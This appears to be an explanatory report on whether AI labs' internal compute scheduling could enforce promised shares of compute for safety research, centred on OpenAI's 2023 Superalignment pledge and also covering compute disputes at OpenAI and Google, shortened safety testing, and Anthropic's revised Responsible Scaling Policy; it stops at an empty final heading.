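# Can internal compute scheduling enforce an AI lab's promised share of compute for safety work?

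## How AI labs divide their compute, and what a binding share would mean

In the AI industry, "compute" means processing power, which includes both the specialised chips that companies use to train models, test ideas and answer customers' requests, and the hours those chips run. An AI company, or lab, has a limited amount, and management decides how much each use gets. One use is safety research, which includes testing models for dangerous behaviour, working out why they behave as they do, and developing ways to keep more capable systems under human control. Much of this research runs on the same chips as the work of making models more capable.

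Safety research brings in little revenue, so people worried about its share of compute have often asked labs to promise a percentage. OpenAI made the best-known promise in 2023, 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, and by most accounts did not keep it. In a LessWrong post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks labs to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares for both safety research and customers, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026).

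Labs already run software that divides their chips among competing jobs, and this software can allocate them by percentage. Whether it could hold a company to a public promise depends on three things: whether it can deliver the promised share, whether an outsider can verify that it did, and whether anything stops management from changing the settings.

### Clusters, jobs and GPU-hours

A cluster is a large set of linked AI chips that many teams in one organisation share. The most common kind of chip is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, though people in the field often use "GPU" for any AI chip, including Google's and Amazon's rival designs. Training a large model spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow connection leaves them all waiting. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) announced a new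 protocol for such networks, developed with five partners. A thousand chips scattered over ten sites cannot do everything that a thousand chips in one hall can, so a team could receive its promised number of chips and still be unable to run its largest experiments.

A job is one piece of work that a researcher submits to the cluster, such as training a model or testing a finished one on ten thousand questions. The researcher states how many chips the job needs, and the job joins a queue. The scheduler is the software that decides which job runs on which chips, and when.

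Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every lab keep a database recording each workload's GPU-hours, user, chip type and purpose, and publish the resulting shares. Their illustration includes a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours, the amount 4,000 chips use in a day.

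GPU-hours count a slow chip and a fast one alike, so a safety team promised 20 per cent of them would get much less than 20 per cent of the computing power if all its hours were on the oldest machines. Dean and Larsen therefore add a step that weights chips by type. The research organisation Epoch AI converts all chips into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100.

### Why rich companies still ration

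Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that, by that measure, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

Few companies publish what they spend the money on. Epoch AI has compiled a breakdown for three: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their finances when they listed on the stock exchange. R&D (research and development) includes training new models. The percentages below are calculated from Epoch's dollar figures.

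| Share of total expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including all other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | counted with staff | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The Anthropic column is the least certain. Epoch built it from press reports of the company's projections and inferred the cost of serving customers from a reported gross margin of 40 per cent on $4.5 billion of revenue. It could not separate pay from other costs. Even so, at all three companies compute makes up more than half of the total, and R&D uses more compute than serving customers does.

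According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about as much as the company spent on everything in all of 2025. At that rate, a fifth of its compute would be worth close to $8 billion a year, a large enough commitment that other teams will notice it.

Those other teams mostly want compute for experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the runs that produced released models took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai were about 23 and 12 per cent. The rest went on testing ideas at smaller scale, generating training data, and building models that were never released. Demand for this work has no obvious limit, since there is always another experiment worth running.

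In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that OpenAI has been short of compute for many years and that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much of it they have. "The most intense internal conversations we have are about that allocation," he said. The shortage also affects customers. Tech Brew (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had dropped its video model Sora partly to free compute, and that Anthropic was metering use during working hours on weekdays.

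More money adds compute only slowly, because labs sign for data centres years ahead, and those that need chips sooner pay more. Epoch AI estimated that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. Anthropic told investors that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, and blamed this for most of a $567 million operating loss in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Fortune).

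A lab's stock of compute is therefore close to fixed over any few months, so extra compute for safety has to come from another use. In a model by the economist Gan, a lab can take it from customers, which doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, or from capability research, which delays them. Among the constant shares Gan tested, a lab loses little by committing to one before anybody knows how well safety research will work, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. This result comes from a calibrated model, and no lab has run the experiment, but it gives some reason to think that promising a fixed percentage is not foolish.

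### Two places to lose a share

A team can lose its compute during allocation, when management decides how much each team may use, or during scheduling, when software carries out that decision job by job.

Suppose a lab with 100,000 identical chips has promised 20 per cent of its compute to safety research. To keep that promise, management would set the safety team's quota (the amount of compute it is entitled to use at one time or over a period) at 20,000 chips. If management instead sets the quota at 5,000 because a product launch is near, the scheduler will correctly deliver 5,000 chips, and every internal dashboard will show the team receiving its full entitlement, even though the lab has broken its promise. Better software would not prevent this, because management sets the quota.

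Suppose instead that the quota stays at 20,000, but other teams' long jobs occupy the chips while the safety team's jobs wait in the queue. The safety team uses an average of 12,000 chips over the quarter. Management can truthfully report an allocation of 20 per cent, even though the delivered share is 12 per cent. A scheduler might prevent this kind of failure.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's safety team received far less than the promised amount in the company's regular compute budget, which management reassesses every quarter. The report cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. If that account is right, the shortfall arose at the first stage.

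For labs inside larger companies, there is a further stage above these two, in which the parent company decides how much compute the lab gets. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs typically get their compute from the parent company, which also uses its chips for other purposes, such as renting them out or choosing what people see in their feeds. The head of such a lab could promise safety work a share of the lab's compute and keep that promise, but safety work would still get less compute if the parent cut the lab's total.

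The second stage is also not very visible from outside the lab. Anthropic spreads its work across four families of chips and several cloud providers, and a "proprietary orchestration layer" matches workloads to chips. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company considers this software the product of years of investment. A lab has commercial reasons to keep such a system's workings secret.

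### Three ways to hold a share

Schedulers offer three main ways to protect a team's share of compute. A tennis club with ten courts that has promised its juniors a fifth of the playing time could use any of them.

The club could put the juniors' name on two courts. The equivalent in computing is a reservation, a set of chips that only one team can use unless the rules allow lending. (A quota without a reservation would let the juniors use any two courts, but only if two were free.) During school hours, the reserved courts stand empty while adults queue beside them, so most clubs would let the adults play there until the juniors arrive. Lending means letting others use a team's idle quota, and reclaiming means taking it back when the team needs it. Sending the adults off in the middle of a set would be preemption, which in computing means stopping or suspending a running job to free its chips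 for another.

Or the club could rule that nobody may interrupt a junior match. In a cluster, this is a non-preemptible tier, a priority class whose running jobs the scheduler may not stop to make room for others. It is valuable for work that takes weeks, because a stopped job loses any work since its last save. But the rule protects only matches that have begun. If the adults' league matches have the same protection and fill all ten courts, the juniors still have to wait.

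The third possibility is a waiting list that accounts for past use. Under this rule, called fair share, a team moves up the queue when it has used less than its set share and down when it has used more. No court stands empty while someone wants to play. Over a month the juniors should get close to a fifth of the court time if they keep turning up, but they may get no court at all on a particular afternoon.

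A lab can combine the three methods, though each falls short in its own way. All three are also open to an override, in which someone with administrative rights changes quotas, priorities or running jobs.

### Binding and auditable

A share is binding if the lab cannot depart from it without another party's consent or a consequence the lab would rather avoid. Labs often make binding promises about compute to their suppliers. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) found that Anthropic's prospectus lists seven infrastructure agreements worth $630 billion, of which 70 per cent by value are "non-cancellable", meaning the company must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The consequence has to be large enough to deter the lab. A fine of $10 million would hardly bind a lab that could put several billion dollars' worth of chips to another use by paying it.

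A share is auditable if an outsider can establish what share was delivered. The outsider needs records of what ran, some way of knowing that the records are complete, and agreement on which jobs count as safety work. Seeing the quota is not enough, as the example of the invented lab with 20,000 chips shows. At present, even the broadest categories of compute are hard to distinguish from outside. Epoch AI had to combine training and research compute in its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending, because how the company separates them is not publicly known.

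A share can be binding without being auditable, and vice versa. Suppose a lab's contract with its head of safety research requires it to pay $5 billion to an independent institute for her research programme if her team gets less than 10 per cent of the lab's GPU-hours in any quarter. She can see the usage figures daily, but a confidentiality clause forbids her to disclose them. The share is binding because management has a strong reason not to cut her team's compute. It is not auditable because nobody outside the company could find out whether her team had received 10 per cent or she had quietly settled for 6.

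A share of compute can be auditable without being binding, and Anthropic is close to having one like that. In September 2026 it published an estimate that safety work had taken about 6 per cent of its R&D compute in one week of July, which EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would monitor such figures with access like that of its own risk staff. That access could make the share auditable. But Anthropic offered the 6 per cent only as a measurement. If it fell to 3 per cent the following quarter, the evaluators could record the fall accurately and the company would have broken no promise.

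The percentage devoted to safety depends on the total it is measured against. Anthropic's 6 per cent is a share of its R&D compute. By Epoch's numbers, R&D made up about 60 per cent of the company's compute spending in 2025. If that proportion still held in July 2026, the same safety work came to less than 4 per cent of all its compute.

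## OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of its compute

OpenAI promised safety work 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by a particular date. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced a team, called Superalignment, that would work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. Leike ran its work on alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The team's goal was to solve the core technical problems within four years.

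Sutskever and Leike wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as able as a human one, and then run it at scale. To get there, they would use AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, automate the search for dangerous behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their methods caught them. This plan needed a great deal of compute because every part of it involved training or running large models. Without enough chips, even good researchers could try it only on a small scale.

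### The wording

The promise appears twice in the announcement. In the opening summary, OpenAI says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, Sutskever and Leike add the period, "over the next four years", and the purpose, "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". They call the new team their chief bet in basic research but expect many other teams to contribute. They also say the team's work is in addition to OpenAI's existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safe.

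The wording of this promise is ambiguous. "Secured" might cover only chips already running, or also chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. "Over the next four years" might mean that the effort would have a fifth of the July 2023 capacity throughout, or that OpenAI would provide some fixed amount of computing before July 2027. "This effort" could mean the team or the problem. The announcement also contains no figure for the compute secured so far, so nobody outside the company could convert the percentage into a number of chips.

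Many readers missed the date. *AISN #14*, a newsletter from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", applying the four years to when OpenAI would secure the compute instead of when it would spend it. Under either description, the team's compute would have grown with the company's. Leike himself left out the date when he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

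The promise helped OpenAI before the company spent anything on it. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the passages on Superalignment from an investigation that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026. Farrow and Marantz report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked of endowing a prize, but in the spring of 2023 argued for a team inside the company instead. They estimate that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told them the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If so, some researchers stayed at OpenAI partly because of the promise, though nobody had defined the 20 per cent.

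### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

Most of what outsiders learned at the time about the team's compute came from a Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Its half-dozen sources described a quarterly budget far below the promised level. One of them said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk of it in the fourth.

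Between the quarterly meetings, OpenAI's researchers could ask for "flex" compute, which is extra capacity beyond a team's budget. Research needs some arrangement of this kind because a team whose experiment works unexpectedly well partway through a quarter will want to repeat it on a larger model straight away, and its budget will not have allowed for that. According to Kahn's sources, senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

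The refusals are stronger evidence against OpenAI than the small budget is. A new team often starts with few chips because it has not yet hired people or designed experiments to use them, and a company could plan in good faith to build up slowly. But a team that keeps asking for more has work ready to run. If management had treated 20 per cent as a minimum, a team so far below it would have had a strong claim on any spare capacity. However, the refusals cannot be compared with other teams' experience, because nobody has published the size of the requests or how often other teams were refused. Managers probably refuse many requests in a company where everyone is short of chips.

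In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, a small-scale stand-in for humans supervising superintelligence. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

By then the team had also lost its main advocate, Sutskever. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and Sutskever, a board member, voted to remove him. The staff rebelled, the company rehired Altman, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five people told Kahn that the team had more trouble getting compute after this. They said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its allocation.

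One source disagreed, and said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning, well before the board crisis. The two accounts could both be partly true, since a shortage can begin in July and worsen in November, but they suggest different remedies. If the team had a reasonable share until it lost Sutskever, then that share depended on his influence, and a rule built into the scheduler might have protected it after he was gone. If the team was short from the start, then OpenAI had never budgeted for the promise, and a scheduler would have had no share to protect.

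### The end of the team

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in the middle of May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. An earlier report in Fortune (2024) quoted Leike as writing that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point". He also wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that it was getting harder to do the research. A little over ten months into the four-year programme, the company told the rest of the team, which had numbered about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and giving them other jobs.

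William Saunders, who had also resigned from OpenAI, gave the same explanation in written testimony to a Senate committee that September. Saunders (2024) wrote that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers left "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful".

OpenAI described the change as a reorganisation and said, as Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, that it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. Safety researchers who work beside the people building the models may have more influence on them, but the move makes a promised share of compute much harder to track. A scheduler gives compute to accounts, and each team normally has one. When 25 people move to several other teams, their jobs run under those teams' accounts, and somebody has to decide whether each job still counts as work on superintelligence.

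### One to two per cent

For almost two years after Kahn's article, the only public estimate was "far less than 20 per cent". Farrow and Marantz then reported that four people who worked on or closely with the team said it had received between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute, according to the passages that thezvi quotes. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips", so the team's share of OpenAI's real computing power was probably even lower. Tech Brew's summary of the investigation includes both points.

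The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for commercial work, which OpenAI disputes. Giving the researchers old chips would not by itself have broken the promise, which covered only the compute the company had secured by July 2023. But a fair fifth of that compute would have included some of the better hardware.

Farrow and Marantz also report that Leike complained to Murati about the shortage, and that she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If the report is accurate, it matters more than the percentage, because it means an executive who helped decide on the team's requests did not regard the public promise as a limit on her decisions. thezvi objects that OpenAI came up with the commitment itself, and that people who act on an offer have a right to be angry when the other side later calls it unrealistic.

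The four people and Kahn's half-dozen sources may well overlap, because the team was small and few others would have known its budget, so they can't be counted as ten independent witnesses to the figure. Some of them had left in protest. Nobody has published usage records, and "the company's compute" might mean everything OpenAI had or only what its researchers used. Still, two separate investigations almost two years apart found that the share was a small fraction of what OpenAI had promised, and OpenAI has not publicly given a different figure.

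Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing their jobs and some for fear of losing their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back vested equity from former employees who criticised it in public. Altman said that OpenAI had never used the clause and was changing the paperwork. Still, for ten months, the only people who could have told the public about the shortfall had good financial reasons to keep quiet.

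### OpenAI's defence

On 22 July 2024 five senators wrote to Altman (U.S. Senate, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to research on AI safety. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied within ten days that the company would continue to uphold the promise, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reported. He described it as at least 20 per cent of the computing resources OpenAI had secured, for AI safety, over a multi-year period. He added that the company had always meant it for safety efforts company-wide, not for one particular team. Altman repeated the next day that the 20 per cent was for "safety efforts across the entire company", in a social media post that NDTV's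 *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reproduces. OpenAI did not say in either statement how much it had delivered so far.

Critics objected that OpenAI had changed who the compute was for. The announcement carried the team's name and mentioned the compute and the team in the same sentence, and people inside and outside the company had understood the compute to be for the team.

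The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI's defence. Sutskever and Leike wrote that they expected many teams to contribute, and the longer version of the promise dedicates the compute to a problem rather than a department. OpenAI could therefore have kept its word by giving the compute to other groups working on superintelligence alignment. But the promise does not cover safety work in general. The same announcement described the new team as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on current models, misuse, disinformation and bias. Counting that work towards the 20 per cent would let OpenAI meet the promise with things it was already doing.

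The leadership's idea of safety work was moving in that direction. According to Kahn, when Altman and Brockman responded to Leike's resignation in May 2024, they emphasised testing the models then in development much more than theoretical approaches to future ones. Two years later, Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", as quoted by Tech Brew.

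A lab can easily reach the promised percentage if it defines safety work broadly enough. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. At that overhead, the company uses 20 GPU-hours on monitoring for every 100 of ordinary work, so monitoring takes nearly 17 per cent of the total. If monitoring counts as safety work, a lab that monitored everything it ran could report that share as safety compute even if its safety researchers ran no jobs. Such monitoring may be very valuable, but it is not the work Sutskever and Leike were recruiting people to do.

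Altman's post also changed the total to which the 20 per cent applied. Kwon kept the reference to compute that OpenAI "had secured", whereas Altman wrote of at least 20 per cent of "the computing resources", with no date. The senators had framed their question in the same way as Altman. Taken literally, his version promises far more than the 2023 one.

### What a fifth of July 2023 comes to

How much larger depends on how fast the company grows. Suppose, as an illustration, that OpenAI's capacity was C in July 2023 and triples every year. Nobody outside the company knows the true rate for those years, but tripling is a fairly modest guess given Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's stock of chips more than quadrupled during 2025.

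After *t* years, capacity is C × 3^*t*. It averages C × (3 − 1) ÷ ln 3, or about 1.8 times C, over the first year, so a fifth of C is about 11 per cent of that year's compute. In the fourth year, capacity averages about 49 times C, and a fifth of C is 0.4 per cent of the year's compute. Over all four years, a fifth of C is 1.1 per cent of the total.

The table gives the same calculation for the other readings. In two of them, OpenAI spreads a single 20 per cent over the period, so the yearly amounts are percentages of C that add up to 20.

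| Reading of the promise | Share of first year's compute | Share of fourth year's compute | Share of all four years' compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, however much the company has | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of C, held for four years | 11% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 5% of C each year | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 1% or 2% of C for three years, the rest in the fourth | 0.5% or 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

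The most generous reading gives more than seventy times as much compute as the least generous. Even the second and third rows differ by a factor of four. If the billion dollars that Farrow and Marantz mention is the price of a fifth of C for the full period, 5 per cent a year is worth about $250 million.

The team lasted less than a year, so the first column is the one to compare with the reported 1 to 2 per cent. If OpenAI had promised a fifth of C throughout, the team got between a tenth and a fifth of what it was promised. If the promise was 5 per cent of C a year, the team got between about a third and three quarters. OpenAI fell short in both cases, and the assumed growth rate hardly affects that conclusion. If capacity doubles each year, the two promised shares are 14 and 3.5 per cent, and if it quadruples, they are 9 and 2.3 per cent, all above the 2 per cent that the team got at most.

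On the back-loaded reading, OpenAI did nothing wrong. The team received about as much compute as the schedule required, or more, and most of it was not due until the year ending in July 2027, which has not finished. OpenAI could still hand over the remaining 14 to 17 per cent of C, which in this illustration is about 0.3 per cent of that year's compute, and say it had kept its promise. No one could have proved a breach in 2024 if OpenAI had insisted on this reading. However, the reading fits the announcement poorly, because a team that hopes to solve a problem in four years can't do much with compute that arrives in the last year.

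If OpenAI had kept giving the team 1 to 2 per cent of its compute, the amount would have grown with the company. By July 2027 the total would have been between nine tenths of the four-year amount in the second row and almost twice that amount. So a steady 1 per cent, which looks like a broken promise in the first year, would have very nearly kept the promise by the end of the fourth. But OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, when 1 to 2 per cent of its compute had added up to only about 2 to 4 per cent of the four-year amount.

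All these figures depend on the assumption that the compute was meant for the team. If every kind of safety work at OpenAI counts, the company may have kept its promise easily, and nobody outside it could show otherwise.

### What a scheduler could have changed

A scheduler needs a number of chips, the account that may use them, and the date the entitlement ends, none of which the announcement contained. If OpenAI had tried to enter its promise in July 2023, an engineer would have had to ask which reading was correct, and Leike would have learned the answer that week. This benefit comes from having to write the promise down precisely, and a one-page memo would have had the same effect.

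A scheduler could not have controlled the quarterly budget, because management sets the quota. By Kahn's account, the main failure was in that budgeting, which took place in meetings.

Scheduling software might have met some flex requests, which teams make for extra compute between budgets. Some of the capacity they ask for is idle, at night or when another group's run finishes early. A lending rule hands out idle chips automatically, so no executive can refuse, and it might have given the Superalignment team a useful amount of extra compute for short experiments. It would not have helped with large runs, because the owners could reclaim their chips at any moment. And if OpenAI's chips were nearly always busy, most flex requests were requests to take compute from another team, which software can settle only by following a priority that management has already set.

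A scheduler could also have dealt with the old hardware by enforcing a separate quota for each type of chip, so that a team with a fifth of the total would also get a fifth of the newest chips. OpenAI would first have had to decide that the promise covered the quality of the chips as well as their number.

A scheduler is best suited to helping a team that has a proper quota but whose jobs still wait behind other people's. Neither investigation mentions this complaint, though it may have happened. Leike's remark about struggling for compute would fit it, and such delays are common on crowded clusters. But for a team with 1 or 2 per cent of the compute, the small share is a bigger problem than the wait.

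The best argument for enforcing the promise in software comes from what happened after November 2023. Under a quarterly budget, a team has to win its share again every three months, and once Sutskever had gone, the Superalignment team had nobody who could do that. A reservation of a fifth of the July 2023 chips would have stayed in place until July 2027 unless a particular person deliberately removed it, and the team would have noticed the removal the same day. But the executives with the authority to order that removal would have been the same ones who were turning down the team's flex requests.

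## Other lab commitments under release pressure

Other commitments, at OpenAI and elsewhere, have come under pressure similar to that on OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of compute for its Superalignment team, and most of them had nothing to do with superintelligence. OpenAI's failure to keep that promise may still be largely due to circumstances peculiar to the team, such as the board crisis and the promise's vague wording.

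### Compute for ChatGPT and Gemini

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the large language models behind ChatGPT. The article, which The Irish Times also ran as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), cites ten current and former employees. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that in the preceding months executives had often refused credits to researchers who did not work on language models, or had given them too few to validate their ideas.

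A small allocation of compute can be nearly as bad as a refusal. If an experiment needs 500 chips for a month to show whether a method works at scale, a team with 100 chips can run a smaller experiment, but the result won't persuade anybody. The team would have received almost nothing it could use, even though a record of GPU-hours would show that it got a fifth of what it asked for.

OpenAI is not known to have promised these teams any particular amount. They could only expect that a company founded as a research lab would keep paying for research. Then Google's Gemini 3 outperformed OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, and in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* reports that in a memo Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and asked staff to delay other efforts, including AI agents and advertising.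 The delays therefore affected likely sources of revenue as well as research.

Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 after seven years. Tworek wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data without forgetting what they already know. People close to Tworek said the leadership rejected appeals for more compute and staff, which led to a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But people familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing architecture was more promising. If so, Pachocki was making a judgement that is part of a chief scientist's job. A guaranteed share of compute would have protected Tworek's project from that judgement whether or not the judgement was sound, and a guaranteed share for safety research would protect safety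 projects in the same way.

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected the employees' account. He said that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment" and includes hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. Chen and the employees could both be right if foundational research includes research on language models. Foundational research could then get most of the compute while everyone not working on language models gets too little.

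Google's researchers have similar complaints. *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation from May that ran in The Star, quotes Andrew Dai, a former researcher in Google's AI lab. He said that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work as a result.

Google once had a more decentralised system at Google Brain, the lab it merged with DeepMind in 2023. Each researcher there received credits to buy chips in an internal market where the price moved with demand. Colleagues pooled credits and spent those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. The credits guaranteed each researcher a budget but not an amount of compute, since the same credits bought less when demand was high. Google still keeps a pool for individual researchers, according to Dai,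 but supply is tight whenever the company is training a large model.

Google said it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" that directs compute to its most important priorities and balances current users' needs against long-term research. The Decoder, citing CNBC, reports that the company allocates capacity among research teams, products and cloud customers years in advance, but that priorities can shift with little notice. An advance allocation gives a research team little security if management can change it mid-project.

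Dai spoke on the record, unlike the Financial Times' sources. However, Dai's account warrants some caution, because Dai had left to found a start-up and argued in the same interview that start-ups give researchers more dependable access to compute. Google did not dispute the pause in its statement.

### Shorter testing

In 2023 OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would test new models for dangerous capabilities before release. OpenAI also adopted a Preparedness Framework, its own rules for handling catastrophic risks. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big test of those rules.

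That July, The Washington Post reported in an article republished by the Sun Journal that testers had squeezed the evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Three people described the pressure anonymously, and one said the company "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but agreed that it was not the best way to do them. The team had rehearsed and had agreed with Murati that, if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. So the company could, in principle, have kept its launch date without releasing a model that failed the tests. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

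Nine months later the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The report cited eight sources, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times also found that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests, which involve extra training on custom data, only on older and less capable models. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that automating tests had made them more efficient.

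Automation is a fair answer to the complaint that testers had only days, because software with enough chips can finish in an afternoon what once took a team weeks. It doesn't answer the complaint that OpenAI had not run some tests on newer models. Neither report proves that OpenAI broke its promise to the White House, because that promise set no minimum length for testing. But according to these reports, OpenAI gave testers less time after saying in 2024 that it would give them more.

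### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic openly changed its best-known safety promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

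Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies finish after more powerful models have appeared. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the higher levels alone. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* quotes Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

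The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

The old promise was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. They also note that Anthropic has not lowered any safeguard already in place. Still, they think dropping the commitment makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

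On 10 February, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public log of the policy that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Under the old policy, if a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic would have had to show how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 removed this obligation. Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on a similar risk, so the change may have made little practical difference.

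The log contains two earlier cases of the same kind. In 2024 Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its next security standard had to withstand, and brought that standard into force the same month. The company disclosed both changes, but a promise doesn't restrict a company much if the company can narrow it just before it applies.

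The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided promises to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. Some of these promises now depend on what competitors do. If every lab adopts that condition, one careless company can release all the others from their promises. The index was published in July, and seven outside experts graded nine companies for it using evidence gathered up to 3 June.

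The institute relies mostly on public documents and a survey of the companies, and it cannot verify the companies' statements. It has also long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out, and several of the experts share its concerns. These are better reasons to doubt the grades, none of which was higher than C+ overall, than to doubt the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a published policy.

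### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

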